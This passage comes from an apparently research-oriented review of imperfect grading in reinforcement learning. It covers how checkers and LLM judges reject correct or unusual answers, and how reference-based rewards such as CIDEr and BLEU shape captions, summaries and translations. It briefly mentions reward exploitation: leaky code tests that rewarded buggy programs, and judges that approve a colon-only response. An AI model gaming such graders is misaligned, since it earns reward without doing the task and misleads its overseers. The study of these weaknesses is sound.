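A grader that rejected 70% of correct programs still improved the model, and did less damage than one that accepted 70% of wrong programs. But the noisy runs all finished below the clean one, and the experiment was too short to show whether they would have caught up. Rad and colleagues also left out the KL penalty. Their analysis implies that with one, training settles at a point that depends on J, so a noisier grader would leave the model permanently worse.

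The flipped-reward result that Gupta and Joshi cite comes from Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems and reversed the rewards for randomly chosen questions, so correct answers to those questions earned 0 and wrong ones earned 1. With 40% of questions reversed, the model peaked at 72.02% on MATH-500, a standard mathematics test, less than four points below the result with no rewards reversed. At 50%, where J is zero, training failed.

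This result has two limitations, though it looks even more reassuring than the Python experiment because J was −1 on each reversed question. First, the reversed questions had nothing in common, so similar questions with correct rewards would tend to undo whatever the model learned from any one of them. Second, MATH-500 consists of other problems, so the score does not measure how training affected the model's answers to the reversed ones.

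This tolerance did not extend to every model family. When Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for 30% of the questions, Llama-3.1-8B's score on the same test fell to zero, although J was still 0.4, where the theory predicts only slower learning. They conclude that mainly models that already reason well are robust to noise.

Another of their experiments suggests that the Qwen result had little to do with the grader's verdicts. They rewarded the model for using any of 40 stock phrases, such as "First I need to", without checking its answers. Its score still peaked at 70.21%. Lv and colleagues infer that training mostly brought out reasoning habits the model already had. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that gains from noisy or random rewards on Qwen2.5 do not carry over to the Llama or OLMo families. Memorised test questions may be part of the reason. Gupta and Joshi report that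 a mathematics version of Qwen2.5, given only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, could complete 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. If a model improves almost regardless of what the grader rewards, its improvement is weak evidence that wrong verdicts are harmless.

Zhu and Kang object to the robustness claim more generally. Earlier work had reported that models learn nearly as well from entirely wrong answer keys, but 16.4% of the "wrong" answers in those keys were right. When Zhu and Kang removed the correct answers and trained a model on the rest, it scored 9 percentage points lower on MATH-500 than with clean training, about the same as when it was rewarded only for putting its final answer in a box. They add that random flips are a poor stand-in for the errors of real checking programs, which make the same mistake every time they check the same answer.

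### Errors aimed at one kind of claim

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call an error random if the chance of a wrong verdict depends only on whether the answer is correct, not on the question or what the answer says. Otherwise the error is systematic, as the early-1980s graders' rejection of the bacterium answer would have been.

If random noise removes 70% of a true claim's rewards, the claim still earns the other 30% and can outperform wrong answers that earn none. A claim that graders always reject can't do this. The model can also learn to avoid systematic rejections. This is harmless if graders are rejecting the formatting, because the model can reformat the same answer. But if they object to the claim itself, the model can avoid rejection only by no longer making the claim.

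A high average J can hide this. If a grader has a J of 0.9 on 980 questions and −1 on the other 20, its average is 0.86, yet training pushes the model towards the wrong answer on all 20. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) found a related pattern in tests of computer code. Overall accuracy on new problems stayed within a margin fixed in advance, but close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, mostly on tasks that could have been identified by inspecting the tests.

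Majority-vote rewards give another example. At the start of one training run described by Gupta and Joshi, the majority answer was correct on only 37% of questions, yet 92% of the individual rewards were right. When the majority was wrong, most of the other wrong answers differed from it and correctly received no reward. This is good evidence for the filtering view, but we learn little from it about the correct answers that lost the vote. Suppose six of a model's 64 samples agree on a wrong answer, four give the correct one, and the other 54 are scattered among other mistakes. The vote scores 54 of the 64 samples correctly, or 84%, but it rejects all four correct samples and accepts six of the 60 wrong ones, so J on that question is −0.1.

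### Blaming the answer key

On the repair view, these failures come from how developers build graders. Zhu and Kang describe errors in checking programs as "often fixable engineering issues", although they consider wrong answer keys harder to fix. In their data, a little over half of the wrongly rejected answers came from problems with several valid answers and a key that listed only one. The rest came from programs that failed to recognise the same answer in a different form. A longer key or a better equivalence check would have fixed these errors, none of which came from false information in the grader. The painkiller answer is similar, since it would earn full marks if developers added a few words to the reference.

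This view can be tested by replacing the grader with one that recognises more correct answers, while keeping the model, the questions and the training method the same. If the view is right, true unusual claims should stop disappearing. Under the old grader, the losses should be greatest where answer keys are shortest, and should fall on the claims it wrongly rejected.

Some evidence supports the broader idea that better grading improves training. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from a dataset that asks models to turn plain questions into database queries, and had to correct 62% of them. Across five models, training on the original examples gave accuracy 5 to 12% lower than training on the corrected ones. In other work that Gupta and Joshi review, a far more accurate checker improved the trained model by only 0.8 points. Neither result settles the prediction, because average accuracy could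 rise or stay flat whether or not training suppressed a small number of unusual truths.

A grader's accuracy is also hard to measure when the test is agreement with people. Lv and colleagues found that a reward model with 85% accuracy trained only a slightly better model than one with 75% accuracy did, while one with 65% did clearly worse. They measured accuracy by how often the reward model matched the choices of human annotators, so if the annotators wrongly rejected a true claim, a reward model that also rejected it would count as correct.

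A repair that makes the grader more lenient will usually also make it accept more wrong answers, and in the Python experiment false positives did more harm than false negatives at the same J. Developers can adjust the balance between these two errors to suit the task. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026), which draws on votes from 28 language models, shows how to choose the number of votes needed for acceptance when wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting an answer are not equally harmful. Requiring three votes out of nine instead of five would protect more minority claims but also let through more errors.

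The grading is harder to repair for the bacterium answer than for the painkiller answer. In 1983, a longer answer key written by leading specialists would probably still have left the bacterium out, and a panel of them would probably have voted it down. To accept it, a grader would have had to judge the Perth results on their merits. Its verdicts would then depend on the strength of the evidence rather than on how many people agreed.

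Better grading would not stop the drift described earlier either, in which a common correct answer replaces a rarer one that earns the same reward. Rad and colleagues also predict this drift when there is no KL penalty, so a model could stop giving the painkiller answer even after developers fixed the answer key.

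## How often graders reject correct answers

The suppression view and the repair view both depend on graders rejecting correct answers fairly often, but they differ on which answers are rejected. Better software would fix the rejection of a familiar answer in unfamiliar notation, but it would help much less when the claim itself is unexpected or seems false to the grader. So the overall error rate matters less here than the content of the rejected answers.

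### Matching rules

Researchers have examined mathematics checkers most closely. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, ran three widely used checking programs on answers to questions from four mathematics datasets and one general-science dataset, which covers subjects such as physics and finance. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, had labelled each answer as equivalent to the reference or not, and its labels agreed closely with those of two people on a sample of 1,000. When a program accepted an answer, it was almost always right to do so. The table gives the share of correct answers that each program accepted. (Researchers also call this share "recall", but here it counts whole answers and not the claims within one.)

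| Checking program | Mathematics, average of four datasets | Skywork-OR1, the hardest of the four for these programs | General science |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERL | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Hugging Face | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.47 |

On average, the programs rejected 7% to 14% of correct answers in mathematics and 42% to 65% in general science. VERL does worst, probably because it mostly compares strings of characters, while the other two can interpret the markup that models use for formulas.

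Two of the rejected answers were clearly correct but written differently from the reference. One gave an angle as 45° instead of π/4. The other wrote out n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)/24 instead of using the standard symbol for the number of ways to choose four things from n.

A larger audit found mostly the same kind of error. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) had a 7-billion-parameter model answer more than 250,000 mathematics problems four times each. A rule-based checker rejected 226,000 answers that were in the required format. Two language models then compared each of these with the reference answer and agreed that 87,000 (38.5%) were correct. Xu and colleagues read 200 of those 87,000 themselves and disagreed with the models on only one.

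The 38.5% is a share of rejections, not the chance that a correct answer is rejected. The model gave about a million answers. If the checker correctly accepted most of the other 774,000, it rejected roughly one correct answer in ten, which is close to the rates for mathematics in the table.

Most of these 87,000 answers differed from the reference only in notation or format. The most common cause was ordinary words in the answer or the reference, where the checker expected only symbols. The next most common were differences in formatting, such as a missing space, and then differences in notation, such as an interval where the reference had an inequality.

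Even a checker's settings greatly affect how often it rejects correct answers. Gupta and Joshi describe a test of four configurations of common mathematics checkers on rewritten reference answers, all mathematically identical to the originals. The strictest accepted 53.8% of the rewrites and the most lenient 95.2%. Whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the failures in one configuration, which supports the repair view.

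However, the programs recognised a smaller share of correct answers as the models giving them got stronger. Huang and colleagues attribute this to complex questions that only advanced models can solve. Correct answers to such questions are more likely to be unusual. Still, notation seems to be the main obstacle there too, since the references evidently contained the right answers already. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to compare answers with references recovered about 86% of the correct answers that the Hugging Face program had missed, and about 90% of the answers the model accepted were correct.

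Rule failures also tend to cluster. Gupta and Joshi report a correlation of 0.53 between failures across eight answers to the same question, although part of that may reflect how hard the question is. So if the rule misgrades an answer in one attempt, it will often misgrade the same answer in others.

Tests of computer code usually err by accepting faulty programs. They check what a program does, so a program with an unusual method passes if its output is right. But tests written by a language model may reject correct programs too. In one audit that the survey covers, 61.9% of the model-written repair tests were defective and rejected even the reference solution.

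### Answers more specific than the reference

Matching did more damage on open questions, where people can describe the same thing at several levels of detail. The benchmark that Antol, Agrawal and colleagues introduced in *VQA* (2015) asks short questions about images. Ten people answer each question, and a model's answer earns

score = min(n / 3, 1)

where n is the number of people who gave that same answer. Full credit therefore requires three matching annotators out of ten.

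Suppose a photograph shows a Jack Russell on a sofa, and the question asks what animal it is. Eight annotators write "dog" and two write "terrier". "Dog" scores 1, "terrier" scores 0.67, and "Jack Russell", the most informative correct answer, scores 0. If three of the ten annotators had mistaken the animal for a fox, "fox" would have scored 1.

Automatic grading of text answers had the same problem. In *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023), Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues had people regrade models' answers to a sample of factual questions, and every model scored higher than it had under exact matching against reference answers. The accuracy of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant model, rose by nearly 60 percentage points when it answered without examples, largely because exact matching can't credit a full sentence when the reference is a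 name. More than half of the correct answers that exact matching rejected meant the same as a reference. Others were more or less specific than the reference, or were different correct answers that nobody had listed.

### Wrong references

Even a perfect matching rule rejects a correct answer if the reference answer is wrong. Gupta and Joshi report errors in 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a test of Python programming, and in about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a collection of human judgments of individual steps in mathematical solutions.

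Reference answers may be wrong more often on advanced science questions. In 2025 FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI systems for biology, checked the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions written by specialists. It estimated that published research directly contradicted about 29% of the reference answers to the text-only questions. The exam's developers later reported an expert disagreement rate of about 18% in a review of biology, chemistry and health questions.

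The way developers choose hard questions helps explain such high rates. The exam kept questions that leading models appeared to get wrong, but a correct answer also appears wrong if the reference is false. Suppose 5% of submitted questions have a false reference, and models fail all of these and 10% of the rest. Out of every 100 submissions, the filter keeps 5 questions with false references and 9.5 with correct ones, so about a third of the finished set has false references. For example, a question about the cause of ulcers with "stress" as its reference would pass this filter because good models answer "a bacterium".

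Developers of training sets often select for difficulty as well. Xu and colleagues, for instance, trained on questions that an 8-billion-parameter model had answered correctly at most 20% of the time.

### Judges that have a reference

Many developers now have a language model grade answers against the reference. This should solve most problems caused by differences in notation, but the model can still apply the reference too strictly. *Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom et al., 2026) used questions about fire-safety law that the public had sent to South Korea's National Fire Agency, with the agency's official replies as references. GPT-4o graded its own answers to these questions, and two of the paper's authors graded them independently.

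The judge and the people agreed on 88.3% of the answers. The people accepted and the judge rejected 10.8% of all answers, and the reverse happened for 0.9%. The people accepted 72% of all answers, so the judge rejected 15% of the answers the people considered correct, while accepting only about 3% of those they considered wrong.

Chae and colleagues report that the wrong rejections occurred mainly when the official reply was brief and the model's answer was more specific. Such answers would be real examples of the same kind as the painkiller answer. But the evidence is thin, because the paper gives no count of these cases, and its example of a wrong rejection elsewhere is an answer with too little detail. The two human graders were also not legal experts and worked from the official replies, so they may have missed errors in the extra details.

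A judge may also disregard the reference altogether. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced the correct references in four question sets with false ones and asked thirteen models to grade answers against them. The judges only had to compare each answer with the reference, so an answer that matched the false reference should have passed.

On a set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge fell from 98.5% to 49.8% when the reference answers were replaced with random false ones of the same type. Half of the answers in this test matched their reference, so a judge that rejected every answer would have scored 50%. Across the judges, accuracy fell especially far on answers that matched the false reference. The drop almost disappeared when the false reference was an answer the judge itself treated as correct.

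The references in this experiment were false and the judges' own beliefs were usually correct, so it doesn't show judges rejecting truths. Judges who trust their own beliefs over the reference could even accept a true answer when the reference is wrong by accident. But the experiment casts some doubt on whether developers can protect an unusual truth just by adding it to the answer key. A judge trained on the textbooks of 1983 might have rejected "a bacterium" even if the answer key listed it.

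Newer judges are much better at following the reference. On the same questions, GPT-5's score fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. The standard version of Qwen-3-30B fell from 98.6% to 49.3%, but a version that reasons at length before its verdict fell from 99.0% to 85.2%. Neither size alone nor clearer instructions helped.

### Judges that have no reference

Without a reference answer, a judge has to rely on its own understanding of the problem. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had fifteen models attempt over 4,000 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and then had the same models judge the answers. They rated each problem's difficulty by how often the models solved it. The models therefore rarely gave the correct answer to the hardest problems.

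Gupta and Joshi report that GPT-4o rejected 49.0% of the correct answers to the hardest quarter of the problems and 0.6% of the correct answers to the easiest quarter. This is the best evidence that the correct answers graders reject are mainly unusual ones, at least when "unusual" means that few models give them.

A likely reason, which Zhou and colleagues found in the judges' written reasoning, is that judges tend to solve the problem themselves and compare their answer with the one they are grading. In 39.1% of its wrong rejections on hard problems, GPT-4o had made a mistake in its own solution. A judge can therefore reject a correct answer because it has made the common error itself.

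Suppose that a question has three options, and the judge always picks a wrong one and accepts only answers that match its own. It rejects every correct answer, so ρ⁻ is 1. If the wrong answers are split evenly between the two wrong options, it accepts half of them, so ρ⁺ is 0.5. J, the average reward for correct answers minus the average reward for wrong answers, is then 1 − 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so wrong answers earn more reward on average.

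Zhou and colleagues use this reasoning to explain a result they observed. On hard reasoning problems, which included questions with only three or four options, the judges did worse than chance, which is equivalent to a negative J. They did not see this in mathematics or on questions with ten options, where a mistaken judge is less likely to agree with a mistaken answer.

The 49.0% figure needs some caution. Some of the hardest problems probably have false references, in which case GPT-4o was right to reject the supposedly correct answer. GPT-4o is also well behind current models, which would find many of these problems easy. But judges that reason at length also rejected more correct answers as the problems got harder, so a better judge may have the same trouble on harder questions.

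Image generation offers a more direct test of whether graders prefer typical outputs to correct ones. *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (Roy, Bhatia and Eger, 2026) pairs images that fit the prompt but look atypical with images that look typical but get a detail wrong. One prompt describes an animal beside a pond, with a single small branch in the background. The correct image shows a cockroach and one branch, while the other shows a cat but gets the branch wrong.

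Most human judges preferred the correct image in 82% to 91% of pairs, depending on whether the images showed animals, objects or people. CLIPScore, a common measure of how well an image matches a text, gave the correct image the higher score in only 25% to 32% of pairs. A measure unaffected by the detail or by how typical the image was would be right about half the time, so CLIPScore seems to score typical images higher. GPT-5 chose correctly in 51% to 56% of pairs, but this result is harder to interpret because Roy and colleagues counted ties as failures.

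They then trained a measure on pairs of this kind, and it ranked the correct image higher in 91% to 98% of new pairs. This suggests developers can correct the bias once they know what to look for, although the new measure's choices still agreed only weakly with people's. The test also has limited bearing on disputed facts, because everyone accepts that a cockroach is an animal, so grading the images correctly did not require accepting a surprising claim.

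### Judges that accept too much

Many model judges accept wrong answers more often than they reject correct ones. *Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven judges on 21 tasks without giving them reference answers. On average, the share of answers that a judge called correct was 11 to 22 percentage points higher than the share that were correct. The gap was 1 to 7 points in school mathematics and 23 to 36 in creative writing, where human preferences determined which answers counted as correct.

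The next table compares the two errors for four graders. The rates for the Korean law judge come from Chae and colleagues, and the others come from Gupta and Joshi.

| Grader | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker, MATH-500 | 10.4% | 0% | 0.90 |
| Model judge, MATH-500 | 16.2% | 33.6% | 0.50 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a mathematics reward model | 39.2% | 2.0% | 0.59 |
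| GPT-4o, Korean fire-safety law | 15% | 3% | 0.82 |

The judge on MATH-500 fits the general tendency to accept too many wrong answers, and Gupta and Joshi mention other judges that could be led to approve a response consisting only of a colon. AceMath-7B-RM is an exception, but its low rate of wrong acceptances may make it look better than it is, because researchers created the wrong answers by artificially corrupting text.

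A lenient judge can still reject true but unusual answers. If 20 of 100 answers to hard questions are correct, a judge that rejects half of the correct answers and accepts 40% of the wrong ones will accept 10 correct answers and 32 wrong ones. That total of 42 is more than twice the number of correct answers, which puts the judge at the lenient end of the range in the eleven-judge study.

The wrong answers that judges accept also tend to be well written. Qwen2.5-72B, one of the judges Zhou and colleagues tested, caught 68% of the incorrect mathematics solutions from a weak model but only 17% of those from a much stronger one. Strong models' wrong solutions contain fewer contradictions and arithmetic slips, which are the easiest errors to spot. Such a judge may therefore be more likely to accept a fluent, conventional wrong answer than a correct answer that few models would give.

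### Form and content

These studies mix two different kinds of failure. A grader rejects an answer for its form when it fails to match the answer to a reference with the same meaning, as with 45° and π/4. It rejects a true answer for its content when the answer conflicts with the reference or the grader's beliefs, or goes beyond them. The bacterium and painkiller answers would both fail because of their content.

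The large audits of matching rules mostly measure whether graders reject correct answers because of their form. Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o to label answers, and Xu and colleagues used two models to check them, but both studies counted an answer as correct if it was equivalent to the reference. If the reference gave the cause of stomach ulcers as "stress" and a model answered "a bacterium", both methods would normally count the rejection as correct. A program that recognises 93% of correct answers by this standard might still reject every true answer that contradicts the reference.

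There is much less evidence about how often graders reject correct answers because of their content. The Korean study describes correct answers that were rejected for being too specific but doesn't count them. Zhu and Kang's mathematics data include problems with several valid answers and only one in the key, but a valid answer missing from the key isn't necessarily surprising. The hardest-quarter result is the most relevant, but it concerns problems that are difficult for models rather than facts that people doubt.

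None of the error rates that Gupta and Joshi compile compares familiar truths with unusual ones that have equally good evidence. A direct test would pair such claims, match them for length and difficulty, and give both to the same grader. Old scientific reversals, such as the cause of ulcers, would make poor tests for today's graders because their training data already include the outcome. Findings that overturned a textbook after a grader's training data were collected would be more useful.

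## What training against written references did to captions, summaries and translations

Developers trained image captioning, summarisation and translation systems to match human-written references for years before they trained chatbots on human preferences. These systems are useful here because we can check a caption against its image, or a translation against its source, without relying on what annotators believe. Most of the evidence dates from before 2025, and developers have since turned to other rewards, partly because of the problems found in this work.

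### Captions and the average annotator

Captioning researchers usually trained on CIDEr (consensus-based image description evaluation), which Vedantam and colleagues introduced in 2015. It compares a model's caption with about five captions that different people wrote for the same image. CIDEr first breaks each caption into phrases of one to four words and gives every phrase a weight:

weight = share of the caption's phrases × ln(all images / images whose references contain the phrase)

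The word "a" appears almost everywhere and gets a weight near zero, while "Persian rug" gets a large one. Each caption is now a list of weights, w. CIDEr measures how similar the model's list is to each human list, using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical lists and 0 for captions with no phrase in common. The last step averages over the m human captions:

CIDEr(c) = (1/m) · Σⱼ cos(w(c), w(sⱼ))

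It also averages over the four phrase lengths. The version researchers normally train on penalises repetition and differences in length as well. Researchers rescale the result, so published scores often exceed 100.

The weighting is there to reward informative phrases, but it also makes an unmatched phrase more expensive. Suppose five people caption a street scene, and all of them mention "bikes" (weight 3) and "street" (weight 2). The model could also mention a sign (weight 4). If no annotator did, a caption with just the first two words scores 1, and adding the sign lowers the score to 0.67. If one annotator in five mentioned the sign, leaving it out is still better, by 0.93 to 0.74. Including it pays only if at least three of the five did. A rarer word raises the stakes but doesn't change the need for a majority. (When annotators disagree about the rest of the picture too, the bar is lower,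 much as with the F1 threshold.)

To train on this score, the model generates one caption by random sampling and a default caption by picking the most probable word at each step. The sampled caption's CIDEr score minus the default's serves as Ψ in the usual reinforcement learning update, so training favours sampled captions that score higher than the default.

Training against written references raised captioning models' CIDEr scores considerably, but the captions became generic. In *Switching to Discriminative Image Captioning by Relieving a Bottleneck of Reinforcement Learning*, Honda, Watanabe and Matsumoto (2022) show a model giving the same caption to four different images. They trace the problem to sampling. Text generators already favour frequent words, and reinforcement learning can only reward words that are sampled, so probability shifts from rare words to frequent ones.

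Their measurements cover 5,000 test images. The last column shows how often a search program, given only the caption, ranked the right image first.

| Captions | Distinct words | Words found in no reference | CIDEr | Right image ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained only to imitate human captions | 935 | 10,661 | 112.2 | 26.5% |
| Model trained on CIDEr | 753 | 7,824 | 127.7 | 26.6% |
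| The same model after their remedy | 1,776 | 11,930 | 103.1 | 32.5% |
| People | – | 17,963 | 88.4 | – |

Two older model designs lost even more of their vocabulary, falling from 689 distinct words to 445 and from 878 to 577.

To remedy this, Honda and colleagues retrained only the model's last layer, which turns its internal representation into words, for a single pass over the human captions. They gave extra weight to words that the CIDEr-trained model gave a low probability. Human raters then found more distinguishing information in the captions and judged them about as accurate as before (4.45 out of 5, up from 4.42), so most of the extra detail was probably true.

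Honda and colleagues blame reinforcement learning rather than CIDEr, but judging from their figures, the score seems partly at fault. Their remedy lowered CIDEr by almost 25 points, and captions written by people scored far below the model's. Even if the optimiser had tried every rare word, CIDEr would have given little reward for keeping most of them.

Other researchers kept the references but weighted them unequally. *On Distinctive Image Captioning via Comparing and Reweighting* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) shows a standard model describing two different rooms as "A living room with a couch and a table". One annotator had described the second room as "bathed in sunlight", but standard training gives that caption no more weight than the others, and the model learns an average of them all. Wang and colleagues gave more weight to rare words and to human captions that overlapped least with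 the captions of similar images.

When Honda and colleagues tested a version of this method, the number of distinct words rose from 753 to 837 and the search program's success rate rose from 26.6% to 27.7%, with no loss in CIDEr. This somewhat supports the repair view, though the gain is small. Reweighting can't help with a detail that no annotator wrote down.

### Checking captions against the image

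Cho, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward*, argued that reference captions often describe only the most salient common objects, so models trained to match them ignore the rest. They dropped the references and rewarded captions with CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image. The first captions trailed off into fragments such as "motion position area", so they added a second reward for grammar. In one street scene, the resulting model mentioned a blue sign that was missing from all five reference captions. The model scored only 71.0 on CIDEr, compared with 124.9 for a model trained on CIDEr, but people preferred its captions by 51% to 31%.

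To measure detail directly, Cho and colleagues asked five people per image to list what was in the background, which objects were present and how the objects related to one another. They then counted how many of the listed words each model's captions contained:

| Training | Background | Objects | Relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of references | 11.6% | 13.0% | 19.8% |
| CIDEr | 13.1% | 23.1% | 22.4% |
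| CLIP and grammar | 21.8% | 25.5% | 27.5% |

The middle row doesn't fit the suppression view well. Training on CIDEr didn't lower any of these figures compared with imitation, and it raised the one for objects by more than three-quarters. It did much worse than the image-based reward on the background, but that is a missed gain, which doesn't count as suppression under the definition used here. Honda and colleagues come closer to showing a loss. They found that words appearing in no reference fell by about a quarter, but they didn't count how many of those words had been correct.

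CLIP also has biases. Roy and colleagues found, for example, that a CLIP-based measure gives higher scores to typical images. Using CLIP instead of references may therefore replace the habits of five annotators with the biases in CLIP's web training data.

More recent work checks individual facts. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CCCaption*, combine two rewards:

completeness = questions about the image that a judge can answer from the caption / all the questions

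correctness = average rating of the caption's separate claims, checked against the image

Four models wrote the questions, about ten per image, because questions from a single model had missed parts of the images. Tang and colleagues used the two rewards to train a model with 2 billion parameters. Across nine sets of images, the share of questions that a judge could answer from the model's captions rose from 50.1% to 52.8%, while a separate correctness score rose only from 70.2 to 70.6.

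They also tried each reward alone. On a set of images that contain text, training for correctness alone raised the correctness score from 82.3 to 83.6 but cut the share of answerable questions from 50.2% to 40.5%. A caption can't be wrong about details it omits, so rewarding correctness can also teach a model to leave out true information. With both rewards, the correctness score was 83.1 and the share of answerable questions was 55.3%.

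A true but unexpected detail does better under this scheme than under CIDEr. If no question covers the blue sign, mentioning it doesn't raise the completeness score. It doesn't lower the correctness score either, as long as the judge, a model with only 2 billion parameters, can confirm the sign from the image.

### True additions to summaries

In news summarisation, references often pushed models in the opposite direction, towards saying more than the source supported. XSum, a widely used dataset, pairs each BBC article with the introductory sentence a journalist wrote for it. Journalists know things that the rest of the article doesn't mention. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020), Maynez, Narayan and colleagues had three people check summaries of 500 of these articles, and all three agreed that 73.1% of the journalists' sentences contained something absent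 from the article.

Models trained on these sentences learned to add material but lacked the knowledge to do it accurately. Between 63% and 72% of their summaries contained additions, and over 90% of the best model's additions were wrong.

Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, found a much better record in a newer model, BART. They checked 2,838 names, dates, numbers and similar items in 800 of its summaries:

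| Item in the summary | Share |
|---|---|
| Supported by the article | 67.7% |
| Absent from the article but true | 15.5% |
| Absent from the article and false, or impossible to verify | 14.8% |
| Taken from the article but misused | 1.9% |

In one case the article mentions only "Mr Juncker", and the summary correctly calls him European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker.

The studies' results differ partly because Maynez and colleagues called a summary factual only if everything in it was true, whereas Cao and colleagues judged each item separately. The difference still matters for the filtering argument, because a reward that penalised everything absent from the article would have removed 441 true items from BART's summaries along with 421 false or unverifiable ones.

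Whether losing those 441 items would be a fault depends on what the summary is for. Someone who asks for a summary of a witness statement wants to know what the witness said, and adding a true fact from elsewhere would mislead them. A newspaper reader, though, is probably better off knowing who Mr Juncker is. Maynez and colleagues favoured allowing summaries to add true information, but reported no consensus among researchers on the question. A model told to stay within the source is following instructions when it drops outside facts, and we shouldn't count that as suppression.

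Cao and colleagues tried to keep the true additions and remove only the false ones. They trained a classifier to predict whether an item was true, using the probabilities that language models assigned to it with and without the article, and whether it appeared in the article. They then penalised the summariser for items classed as false. The share of items absent from the source fell from 42.0% to 37.2%, while the share classed as true additions rose from 21.4% to 24.0%. The same classifier supplied both the reward and the figures for true additions, so those figures may overstate the method's benefit.

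This approach is better suited to checking a well-known fact, such as Mr Juncker's job title, than a surprising discovery. The classifier tends to label improbable items as false, and it learned from annotators who counted an addition as false if they could find nothing online to confirm it. Both would count against a true claim that few people had written about.

General-purpose models trained on human preferences have since replaced systems built around a single reference summary for much of this work. Their summaries, too, can either stay within the source or add useful background.

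### Translations better than their references

Translation researchers have long relied on BLEU, a score that counts how many of a translation's words and short phrases also appear in a reference:

BLEU = BP · exp(¼ · (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + ln p₃ + ln p₄))

Here p₁ is the share of single words that match, p₂ the share of two-word phrases, and so on. BP is a penalty for translations shorter than the reference.

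Two good translations may share few phrases, so a good translation can score poorly against a reference. Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020) describe a less obvious problem in *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*. Human translators tend to follow the word order and vocabulary of the source, so BLEU favours systems that do the same over systems that write more natural sentences. The researchers asked linguists to paraphrase the references as much as possible. Scores based on the paraphrases matched human rankings of 22 English–German systems better than scores based on the originals, with a rank correlation of 0.91 instead of 0.88, even though raters judged the paraphrases slightly less accurate.

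Adding a second ordinary reference helped less, raising the correlation only to 0.90. This was probably because both references had the same stilted style, much as raters can share a bias.

A follow-up study, *Human-Paraphrased References Improve Neural Machine Translation* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2020), compared two systems, one designed to maximise BLEU against such standard references and the other to maximise it against paraphrased ones. On standard references, the first scored 45.0 and the second 39.8, a gap that would normally have been enough to prefer the first. But professional linguists rated the second higher for quality, at 4.72 out of 6 against 4.27, and found it more fluent in 64% of comparisons, against 27% for the first.

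One of the choices was whether to average the predictions of four models. Averaging raised the standard score by up to 1.9 points but lowered the paraphrased score by 0.3. Freitag and colleagues suspect that averaging favours common, average language that all the models agree on. Optimising for the reference had a similar effect to CIDEr training, although here people selected designs by their scores instead of using reinforcement learning.

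Reference translations can also be wrong or incomplete. Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, give the example of a Chinese sentence about a man named Martelly and Haiti's Provisional Electoral Council. The human reference, "It is Martelly's fifth CEP in four years", doesn't explain the abbreviation. Two translation models spelled out the council's name, as the source does, so a strict comparison with the reference would lower their scores.

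Xu and colleagues estimated how common this is using two automatic scorers that compare a translation with its source, without a reference. For translations into English, the scorers rated the output of GPT-4 and a smaller specialised model above the human reference in 54% to 79% of cases. For translations from English, the range was 35% to 49%. The scorers are also models and may be biased, so the exact shares are uncertain.

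Training the specialised model to imitate the best-scoring of the three versions of each sentence instead made little difference. When Xu and colleagues tried this, one scorer's average for translations out of English fell from 82.7 to 82.4. Training the model to prefer the best version over the worst raised the average to 85.7. Bilingual raters also preferred the resulting model in a separate test on Chinese–English translation, giving it 5.16 out of 6, compared with 4.86 before this training.

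Preference learning has become a common alternative to copying references. *Modeling User Preferences with Automatic Metrics* (2024) explains that imitation typically aims at a single translation, while preference learning compares several and can pick up subtle differences in quality. Preference learning still depends on the person or system that decides which translation is better.

### When plain overlap worked

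Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *BLEUBERI*, found that BLEU worked well as a reward for a chatbot, despite the problems described above. They took 889 prompts for which people had chosen between two chatbot answers, and checked how often BLEU scored the chosen answer higher. With five references written by other language models, BLEU matched people's choices 74.2% of the time, compared with between 76% and 78% for two dedicated reward models and 65.1% for always choosing the longer answer.

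A 7-billion-parameter model's average score on four tests of instruction following rose from 34.3 to 44.6 after training with BLEU as the reward, and to 45.9 with a reward model. With random rewards it reached only 35.3, so, unlike in some other cases, the improvement depended on what was rewarded. On creative tasks, the BLEU-trained model scored 66.7, nearly the same as the 67.2 of the one trained with a reward model. An automatic fact-checker rated the BLEU-trained model's answers more factual on two of three question sets and about the same on the third.

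One of their examples shows how counting the phrases an answer shares with a reference can reward truth. A user asked for the world's population in 2000, and the reference gave 6.1 billion. An answer with that figure scored 0.18, while one with 6.955 billion scored 0.10. If the reference had contained the wrong figure, the same method would have scored the wrong answer higher.

The quality of the references therefore explains much of the result. BLEU's agreement with people was above 72% with a single reference from a strong model, but 60.9% with one from a very small model, which is worse than just choosing the longer answer. The filtering argument is strongest when the references are much better than the model being trained, because most departures from them are then mistakes. BLEU also did poorly on mathematics, where the same answer can be written in many ways.

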